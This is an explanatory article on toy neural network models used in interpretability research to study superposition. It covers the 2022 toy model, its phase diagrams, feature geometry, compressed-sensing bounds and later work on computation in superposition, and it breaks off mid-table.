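# Toy models in interpretability: how small synthetic networks are used to study superposition

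## How the toy model works and why features can share a dimension

A toy model is a very small neural network that researchers train on invented data to isolate one phenomenon. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how the network gets from input to output. They may suspect that some pattern of activity in a language model represents the French language, but they can't check the guess against a list of the model's true features, because no such list exists for any network large enough to be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives the lack of a list as its reason for building a setting with known features, each of which records whether a particular word appears in a passage of real text. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features first, trains the network on them, and can then see exactly where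 the network represents each one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, popularized the use of toy models in interpretability. It shows that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The smallest case can be worked out in one line of arithmetic.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A neural network layer with m neurons represents its input as m numbers, called activations, which together give a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a text. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in this space. A feature moves the activations along its direction in proportion to its strength, and when several features are present, their movements add up.

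Each neuron's axis is also a direction in the space, so a single neuron can represent a single feature. Researchers call such a neuron monosemantic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and found none. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

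The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore use superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. If features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic.

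Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, can occur without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues take two features, each aligned with one neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition. The relevant evidence is how much the feature directions overlap and whether some readout can still recover the features' values despite that overlap.

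Overlap between feature directions causes interference. A network reads a feature's value by measuring how far the activations extend along that feature's direction. If another active feature has an overlapping direction, the reading also picks up some of that feature, which is a false signal.

The idea that features can share a dimension is older than the toy model. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector standard methods learn for a word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses (the garment, the drawn match), and they recovered approximate sense vectors from the sums. Olah and colleagues then used the word "superposition" for something they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that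 mostly detect dogs. Compressed sensing gave mathematical grounds for thinking such a scheme could work, since a long list of numbers can often be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries if most of the entries are zero, but researchers still lacked a network in which they could check.

### The network and its data

The input to the 2022 toy model is a vector x with n entries, one per feature. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The experiment tests whether the toy model can compress x into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it.

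Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation probability p = 1 − S, the chance that a feature is nonzero on a given input, is often more convenient to use. In the basic version, the features are independent and all have the same p. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error on it counts. These choices imitate three properties that *Toy Models of Superposition* assumes real data has: most features are absent from any given input, as most positions in an image contain no dog's head; there are more features worth representing than neurons; and some features matter more than others. The paper describes the uniform distribution as an arbitrary choice.

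The network squeezes x into a hidden layer of width m, smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The readout reuses these directions through the transpose Wᵀ, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. It then adds a bias bᵢ to each output and applies the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The product WᵀW fully describes the geometry of the feature directions. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature contributes to its own readout. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which shows how strongly feature j leaks into the readout of feature i.

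Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error small, weighted by importance and summed over inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison the authors also train a linear model, which is identical except that it has no ReLU: x′ = WᵀWx + b.

The hidden layer h has no ReLU in either model. Rotating all the feature directions together would not change WᵀW or any output, so the individual axes of the hidden layer have no special meaning. Researchers can therefore use this first model to study directions and dimensions, but to study single neurons they need a variant with an activation function in the hidden layer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses the same network, but simplifies it by giving every feature equal importance.

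### Two features in one dimension

With n = 2 and m = 1, the hidden layer is a single number, h. If W = [1, −1] and b = 0, then h = x₁ − x₂, so the first feature raises h and the second lowers it. Before the ReLU, the two outputs are h and −h.

| Input | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

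The model reconstructs the first input exactly because the ReLU removes the false −0.8 that interference puts in the second output. The linear model has no ReLU, so it returns (0.8, −0.8). The second input works the same way with the signs reversed. The model gets the third input wrong, and a better readout couldn't fix this. The input (0.3, 0) also produces h = 0.3, so the hidden layer doesn't preserve the difference between the two inputs.

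One number can represent two features as long as they seldom occur together. The feature values must also never be negative, a condition that the tutorial *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* lists alongside sparsity. If the first feature were −0.8, the readout would be the same as if the second feature were +0.8.

Whether sharing is worth it depends on how often the collision happens. Suppose both features have importance 1. With the shared code, an error occurs only when both are active, which has probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the expected loss of sharing is

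p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and let the bias fill in the average value of the second, which is p/2. The first feature then comes back perfectly. The loss is the variance of the second:

p/3 − p²/4.

At p = 0.1, the shared code has a loss of 0.0033 and the dedicated code has a loss of 0.0308, about nine times as much. Both features are zero on 81% of inputs and exactly one is active on 18%, and the shared code handles all of these without error. It fails only on the remaining 1%, where both features are active. Its advantage shrinks as features become more common and disappears at p = 4/7. When both features are always active, the shared code has a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the dedicated code.

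The exact threshold depends on the details of the example. Shi and colleagues work through the same example with features that are simply on or off, and with a dedicated code that guesses zero for the missing feature. The loss is 2p² for sharing and p for the dedicated code, so sharing has the lower loss when p is below 1/2. In both versions, the loss from leaving a feature out grows roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing grows with p², so sharing must have the lower loss when features are rare enough.

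Both calculations compare two fixed solutions, but training can find others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. The best weights often resemble one of the solutions above without matching it exactly. McGrath also found a third kind of solution, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign, so the network returns the average of the two values for both features. This solution occurs when both features are common and important. The expected loss of plain averaging is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other.

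### Benefit against interference

The two-feature case is an instance of a general trade. Storing a feature lowers the loss, because the network no longer has to guess its value. Storing it in a space that is already full raises the loss through interference. Elhage and colleagues adapt earlier work on linear networks to write the trade down for the linear model, where the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

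The first sum penalizes features whose directions are missing or too short, and the second penalizes overlap between directions. Because the overlap is squared, a negative overlap adds the same penalty as a positive one of the same size.

Putting the one-dimensional codes into this formula shows why the linear model gains nothing from sharing a dimension. When the features are equally important, the dedicated code W = [1, 0] has a loss of 1, all from the feature it leaves out. The shared code W = [1, −1] represents both features but has a loss of 2 from interference. Shrinking the shared weights to 1/√2 and −1/√2 makes the two loss terms ½ each, for a total of 1, the same as the dedicated code. No other weights give a lower loss. Shi and colleagues reach the same limit by analyzing the readout. Given x₁ − x₂, the best linear estimate of either feature leaves half of its variance unexplained,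 however rare the features are, so the total error is the same as from leaving out one feature entirely.

Making the features rarer scales down both penalties equally, so the linear model's best W does not change. This solution is in effect principal component analysis, the standard technique for summarizing data by the few directions that matter most. The model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

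The ReLU breaks the tie. Elhage and colleagues sort the loss by how many features are active at once. For very sparse data nearly all the weight falls on inputs with no active feature or just one. When only feature i is active, at full strength, the interference term for feature j becomes

Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

If the overlap is negative and the bias is zero or below, the output for feature j is zero when the feature is absent, so the interference adds no error. The network can also cancel a small positive overlap by learning a large enough negative bias, but that bias lowers the output when feature j is present, and the network has to lengthen the feature's direction to compensate. The remaining error comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

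### The first demonstrations

A network trained in the ordinary way, by small adjustments from a random start, may not find such a code, so Elhage and colleagues trained networks to see whether they would. Their first example has five features of differing importance and a hidden layer of width two, so the feature directions can be drawn as arrows on a page.

At 0% sparsity every feature is always active, and the network behaves like the linear model. It gives the two most important features perpendicular arrows and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity (p = 0.2) it stores four features and leaves out only the least important one. Their arrows form two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines, and each pair uses the W = [1, −1] code. At 90% sparsity it stores all five, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

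Unlike opposite pairs, the pentagon produces positive interference between features. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so for arrows of length 1, an active feature adds about +0.31 of its value to the readout of each neighbour and about −0.81 to each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference, but the positive interference remains as error unless the biases cancel it. Once features are rare enough, the benefit of representing all five evidently outweighs this interference.

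A second experiment has n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with importance 0.7ⁱ, so each feature is 30% less important than the one before. The sixth feature, the first that a linear model has no room for, is about a sixth as important as the first. Twenty arrows in five dimensions cannot be drawn, so *Toy Models of Superposition* reports two numbers for each feature. The first is the length ‖Wᵢ‖, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The second is the sum of the squared overlaps of all the other features with the direction of feature i. It is 0 if no other feature overlaps with that direction, and a value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate feature i's readout as strongly as feature i itself.

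The linear model learned only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, but it began to store extra features as they became sparser. The less important features went into superposition first, in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions until sparsity increased further. This order follows from the trade-off described above, since an error on a more important feature adds more to the loss. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition, the biases had turned negative, and positive interference had appeared, as in the pentagon. A larger model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results, apart from scale. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced these basic results, and their comments were published with the paper.

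## When features share dimensions and what arrangements they form

In a network with 20 features, whether one feature shares a dimension depends on the other 19, so it is hard to find a rule for when this happens. Elhage and colleagues therefore went back to two features and a hidden layer of width one. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

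### The phase diagram

The results form a map with three regions. In two of them, features are common, and the network gives the whole dimension to whichever feature is more important and does not represent the other. In the third, features are rare and the two share the dimension. The boundaries look sharp, and Elhage and colleagues call the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

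A short calculation gives nearly the same map. Suppose the network can use only three codes: W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and the shared code W = [1, −1]. If the second feature has importance I, sharing has an expected loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and leaving the second feature out has a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, sharing has the lower loss when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share a dimension only if the probability p that each is active is below 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first (I = 0.1), it is worth storing only if p is below 0.16. If it is ten times as important (I = 10), it should be stored alone when p is above 0.16. The best code changes abruptly at each threshold because the loss curves of two codes cross there.

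Trained networks can also learn codes outside this list, such as the averaging code in Tom McGrath's exact solution. In that solution, the weights with the lowest loss shift smoothly from one arrangement to another across part of the boundary as sparsity changes. This explains the blurred patch in the trained diagram around the point where the three regions meet. The change from the shared code to the averaging code, however, appears to be abrupt. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, and near a transition the better one can be much harder for training to reach. A phase diagram made from trained networks therefore shows the codes that training reached, which may not be the best possible ones.

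McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research each independently reproduced the phase diagrams. Sachan also found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the position of the boundaries depends on the ReLU as well as the data.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features in two dimensions and again found sharp boundaries. Their calculation compared codes that drop a feature with codes that point two features in opposite directions. They left out the code that spreads all three features evenly, 120 degrees apart, which is the natural choice when the features are equally important and equally rare. Larger networks used many such arrangements.

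### Fractions of a dimension

The next experiment had m = 30 dimensions and n = 400 independent features, all equally important and equally rare. The sum of the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² is roughly the number of stored features, so dividing m by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

As features become rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature falls, but it levels off at 1 and again at 1/2. At 1/2, the features form opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension, and they keep this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

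To see what individual features were doing, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including i itself, extends along that direction. A stored feature that overlaps with no other has Dᵢ = 1, and a missing feature has Dᵢ = 0.

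In an opposite pair, each feature lies fully along the other's line, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 occur twice each, and their squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so

Dᵢ = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

Five features share two dimensions, and each gets two fifths of a dimension. Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley explained why these shares add up to the number of dimensions, using leverage scores from linear algebra. A vector's leverage score measures how much it contributes to a set of vectors, and the scores always sum to the number of dimensions the set spans. Feature i's dimensionality, Dᵢ, never exceeds its leverage score, and the two are equal when the directions are evenly spread. The dimensionalities therefore sum to m when the features are packed efficiently, and to less than m otherwise.

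In the trained networks, the values of Dᵢ cluster at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponds to a particular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is roughly a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar plots of feature dimensionality and reported that it took very little effort.

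### Points on a sphere

These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere. If every stored feature has length 1 and every bias is zero, the benefit of storing a given number of features is the same in every arrangement, and on inputs with one active feature the only remaining loss comes from positive overlaps. Training then has to spread the features over a sphere to keep that loss small. For eight charges the Thomson solution is the square antiprism rather than the more familiar cube, so finding an antiprism in a trained network is decent evidence for the comparison.

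For five charges, the solution is a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. The networks show features at Dᵢ = 2/3 and 1/2, with no cluster at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. This is because the three features in the triangle share a plane and the two at the poles share a line perpendicular to it, so the two groups don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this kind of splitting explains why shapes from one, two and three dimensions appear in a 30-dimensional layer. The layer divides into small perpendicular subspaces with a few features in each, which limits how many features can interfere with one another.

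The triangle's three feature directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same readout as an input with none. When features are sparse and independent, all three being active is the rarest combination, so this ambiguity adds little to the average error.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and probably results partly from their particular model. In a later comment, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah added that the shapes tend to be cleaner when more features compete for space and training lasts longer.

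The shapes also become less regular when features differ. With five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the network forms a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes more common, the other four move away from it, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. The loss curves of the two arrangements cross at this point, as they do in the two-feature diagram. Training often gets stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers had to fit each network several times and keep the best result.

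### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent. Real features often occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with sets of correlated features that are always active on the same inputs, although their values vary independently. They also made anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time.

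Anticorrelated features end up in opposite directions. The one input that the shared code gets wrong, with both features active, never occurs.

Correlated features are harder to fit into shared dimensions, because any interference between them occurs every time they are active. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network makes the features within each pair perpendicular. A larger network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions does much the same. Features within each set are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap is between features from different sets. If this held in real networks, researchers could study some narrow kinds of input as if there were no superposition.

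With three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, not every pair can be perpendicular, so the six directions form a hexagon with correlated features side by side. Neighbouring directions reinforce each other when both features are active, whereas opposite directions would cancel.

When features are more common, correlated pairs collapse, meaning that the network stores a single direction for the sum of the two features, (a + b)/√2, and discards their difference. In the experiment with three pairs, none collapsed at p below about 0.05, one had collapsed between 0.05 and 0.15, and all three had by 0.25. Above about 0.5, the network was close to ordinary principal component analysis. Collapse makes a toy model a less reliable guide to its own features because one direction represents two features that the researcher defined separately.

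Correlations in the data influence which features share dimensions, so two networks may group the same unrelated features together. A test that compares two networks and looks for neurons whose meanings differ between them could therefore miss some polysemantic neurons, because it depends on networks grouping features at random.

### Jumps during training

The arrangements also change abruptly during training. Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality in a network that ended with all its features in opposite pairs. Some features kept the same dimensionality for a while, then jumped to another value or swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. Wu and Mossing reproduced the jumps, and McGrath's double minima may explain them, since a network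 could stay near one minimum before moving to a better one.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the case of two hidden dimensions more closely. They derived a formula for the loss and found that regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. In their experiments, training moved from simple arrangements with high loss to more complex ones with lower loss, and the polygons influenced the path it took.

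Slow training can also produce misleading results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiments with 20 features in 20 dimensions, so no feature needed to share a dimension. After 1,500 training steps at p = 0.01, about 82% of the features still appeared to be in superposition, but after 8,000 steps none did. Each rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network needs longer to separate it from the others.

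### From a few features to ten thousand

The polygons and polyhedra describe small groups of features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore of MIT studied what happens when both the number of features and the number active at once are large. They trained the same network on n = 10,000 identical features and varied the hidden width. On average, Ē = 50 features were active on each input, so p = 0.005.

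Narrow networks store only some of the features, even though all the features are alike in the data. The stored features have directions of length about 1, and the rest have lengths close to 0. As the layer widens, the network stores more features, and by a width of about 350 it stores all 10,000. Superposition is present both below and above this width, because the network stores more features than it has dimensions in both cases.

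The explanation is again a comparison between storing a feature and dropping it. Dropping one costs roughly (v̄² + σ²)Ē/n, where v̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of an active feature's value. This cost doesn't depend on the width. Storing a feature exposes its readout to interference from about 50 others, and the theory treats the sum of these small overlaps as random noise. The average squared overlap between two directions is about 1/m, so the noise shrinks as the layer widens. The bias and the ReLU remove most of it from inactive features. If the network stores everything, the remaining loss per feature is approximately

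(2σ²Ē² / nm) log(n/Ē).

The two costs become comparable at a critical width that grows as

m* ~ Ē log(n/Ē).

For the values used in the experiment, the theory's limiting formula gives a constant of 1 with natural logarithms, so m* is about 50 × 5.3 = 265. This is somewhat below the observed 350, but the formula is exact only in the limit of very many features. It already includes a factor of two, because storing one more feature also adds noise to the readouts of all the others. The network therefore continues to leave features out beyond the width where a feature's own error would be the same whether it was stored or left out.

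Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to Ē and depends only weakly on m. Above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, so it grows roughly as Ē² and falls as 1/m.

With this many features, nearly all the directions overlap slightly instead of forming separate small shapes. In a version of the network that required every direction to have the same length, the average squared overlap reached the smallest value mathematically possible. One trace of the opposite pairs remained, in that training made large positive interference, which the ReLU lets through, rarer than in random noise.

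Bal found similarly diffuse sharing in a much smaller network, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and p = 0.01. Bal treats it as a separate regime because the network clearly stores every feature, but the reported dimensionality of each is only 0.08. But Bal's formula uses Wᵢ in the denominator where the 2022 definition uses the unit vector Ŵᵢ. The feature vectors in this network have squared lengths of about 1.40, so the original definition gives about 0.11. This is close to the 0.125 that an even split of 20 dimensions among 160 features would give, so the result looks like ordinary crowding.

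### The compressed-sensing bound

The critical width has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing. Recovering a list of n numbers, of which at most k are nonzero, takes a number of measurements at least proportional to k log(n/k). Elhage and colleagues proved that the same bound applies to their model if it reconstructs sparse inputs accurately and if W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. With k = pn, the bound becomes

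m ≥ constant × n p log(1/p).

For a fixed activation probability, then, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. The network could use the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions only if the number of features active at once stayed small. If the constant is 1, each dimension has room for about 38 features at p = 0.005 and about 260 when features are ten times rarer, at p = 0.0005.

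The compressed-sensing bound concerns what can be recovered and the critical width concerns what is worth storing, so they wouldn't obviously agree. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) help to connect them in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They use the same ReLU readout with on-or-off features, and ask when the output is nonzero for exactly the active features. If the directions are well spread and the active features are random, this works with high probability for up to about m/log n active features, which matches the critical width apart from the details of the logarithm.

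A guarantee for *every* combination of active features requires a much larger width. Even with the best-spread directions that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyze, it holds only up to about √m active features, so the width m must grow as the square of their number. Shi and colleagues also report a nearly quadratic requirement for purely linear readouts, whereas slower methods that search for a sparse solution need a width that grows linearly with the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. The toy model's single ReLU step therefore comes close to the compressed-sensing rate on typical inputs but can fail on some combinations. Training minimizes the average loss, which hardly changes if those combinations are rare enough.

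### Sharp and continuous transitions

*Emergent phases of superposition*, the MIT study, describes its transition as continuous, while the 2022 phase diagrams have mostly sharp boundaries, because the two measure different things. The 2022 diagrams show one feature in a two-feature network, and its direction changes abruptly when another code becomes better. The MIT study measures the fraction of all features that the network stores. Below the critical width, each feature's direction still has either substantial length or almost none, but storing one more feature out of 10,000 raises the fraction by only 0.0001, so the fraction rises smoothly until it reaches 1.

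The 2022 paper uses "phase" more loosely, for any discontinuous change in the best solution. Guo, Liu and Gore use it in a sense closer to that of physics, where a transition becomes exact only as the system grows without limit. Their transition is continuous because the stored fraction reaches 1 without a jump, and it counts as a transition because the loss depends on the width differently on each side.

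When some features are moderately more common than others, the network stores the common ones first, and it needs a greater width to store every feature than it would if all were equally common. When the frequencies are very unequal, the lengths of the feature directions vary continuously from the most common feature to the rarest, so there is no clear line between the features the network stores and those it drops.

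## Computing with shared neurons, and testing methods on known answers

The storage model only has to return its input, but the layers of a useful network also calculate new values from the features they hold. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can do computation in superposition, which means calculating functions of more features than there are neurons.

### The absolute-value model

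"Toy Models of Superposition" first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of its storage model. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer. But copying a value doesn't require a ReLU, and the trained networks could avoid its effect. If the hidden layer had biases, for example, they all became positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

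The absolute value |x| does require one, because its graph has a corner at zero. Elhage and colleagues let active features range from −1 to 1 and trained a network to output the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron responds to positive values and the other to negative ones. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. The main experiment had n = 100 features and only m = 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each:

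h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Training set W₁ and W₂ separately, and each feature was 20% less important than the one before.

When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. When they were rare enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. In between, many neurons stayed monosemantic, mostly those for the most important features, while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one large weight from a main feature and smaller weights from a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, and the other features show up only in its weaker activations. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where a neuron can look easy to interpret until they check its weaker activations.

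In one network with little sharing, Elhage and colleagues traced how the weights limit interference. Suppose a neuron reads features a and b with weights 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If a = 0.6 and b = 0, the neuron's activation is 1.2, which adds the correct 0.6 to the output for a but also adds 2.4 to the output for b, which should be zero. If b = −0.6 and a = 0, the activation is 0.3, which adds the correct 0.6 to the output for b and only 0.15 to the output for a. With weights of equal size, each feature would add as much to the other's output as to its own. The unequal weights cut one of these leaks to a quarter of that amount and make the other four times as large.

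A second neuron removes the large leak. When a is positive, it pushes the output for b below zero, and the final ReLU sets that output to zero. This can suppress b's output when both features are active, but they rarely are. The pattern explains most of the sharing in this one network, apart from a few weights that seem to act as small biases.

Each level of sparsity is a different task, so losses can't be meaningfully compared across levels, and the experiment doesn't measure how much computation the network gains by sharing neurons. Theory suggests that computing with features takes more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a counting argument about the AND of two on-or-off features, an output that is on only when both inputs are. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordering of d′ such outputs, given suitable weights. Specifying the ordering takes about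 d′ log d′ bits. A fixed number of layers of width m has about m² weights, so if each weight has limited precision, d′ can't grow faster than about m²/log m. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with m when only a fixed number are active at once. The limit on computation applies to a design that must handle every ordering, and a single specialized function may need fewer neurons.

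### The compressed-computation dispute

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, as a test case for a method of splitting networks into parts. The task was to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. The network first gives each feature a fixed random direction in a layer of width 1,000. Fifty neurons read from this layer and write back to it, and a residual connection adds the layer's original values to what they write. The network then reads each output along its feature's direction. The residual connection should supply x, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(x).

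Without sharing, the obvious solution gives each neuron one feature and ignores the other 50 features. An active feature is positive half the time, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network achieved a lower loss. Braun and colleagues nevertheless called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition", because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should. They left the distinction for later work.

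Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the gain. They had first posted the result in June 2025. The random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection returns (I − M)x instead of x, where I is the identity matrix and M contains the small overlaps between directions with their signs reversed. To reach the target, the neurons must therefore supply

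ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term unintentionally mixes a little of every other input into each output. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. Its loss went straight back to the baseline.

The size of the mixing also mattered. With random numbers in place of M, the gain was largest when their typical size was about 0.03, which is close to 1/√1000, the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Braun and colleagues chose a width of 1,000 because the network beat the baseline there, so they probably selected, without knowing it, a setting where the mixing helped a lot.

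The explanation is incomplete. The neurons mostly read and write along the 50 strongest directions of M. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, but they don't match the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues point out that 0.0833 is the right baseline only without mixing, and Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, the test with M = 0 is hard to explain if the network was sharing neurons to compute 100 ReLUs.

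Braun and colleagues designed the task and data themselves and could inspect every weight, but the result was still easy to misread. Their baseline assumed that the neurons had one function when they had two. A lower loss showed that the network was doing something the baseline didn't, but finding out what required a controlled change to the task.

### Why the loss function matters

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, returned to the problem with a new co-author in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026). They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). When they trained the network on squared error, it learned only half of the 100 features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all of them about equally well.

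An example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. A network that ignores half the features has an error of 1 half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5 with either squared or fourth-power error. A network that shares neurons might compute the active feature correctly but add an error of 0.1 to each of 50 other outputs. Its loss is 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 with squared error, but 50 × 0.1⁴ = 0.005 with fourth-power error. Higher exponents penalize a few large errors much more than many small ones, and sharing replaces large errors with small ones. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly across features.

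Squared error was enough to produce sharing in the 2022 absolute-value model, probably in part because that model has biases and a ReLU on its outputs, which can remove small leaks. The compressed-computation network has neither, so every leak adds to its error. The linear storage model gained nothing from sharing for much the same reason.

The evidence for computation in superposition is stronger this time because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. When a feature is active and positive, its neurons turn on, while the others receive small negative inputs that the ReLU sets to zero. The readout approximately inverts this code. To test this account, the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons. For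 every pair of features with sets of the same size, the second feature then had the largest output.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also replaced the trained weights with a version with only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the readout. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for ignoring half the features. In the shared solution, active outputs are about 81% of their correct value, which also reduces the leaks into other outputs. They can't fully explain the remaining variation in the weights.

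Other tasks produce different kinds of sharing. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons and 4,950 outputs, one for each pair. After training, every neuron responded to every input and contributed to every output, whereas published constructions for this task connect each neuron to only a few inputs.

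Each neuron's input weights took roughly two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: both weights high, both low, or one of each in either order. With a bias of 0.05, the activations of these groups when no other input is on are:

| Inputs on | Both high | Both low | High, low | Low, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
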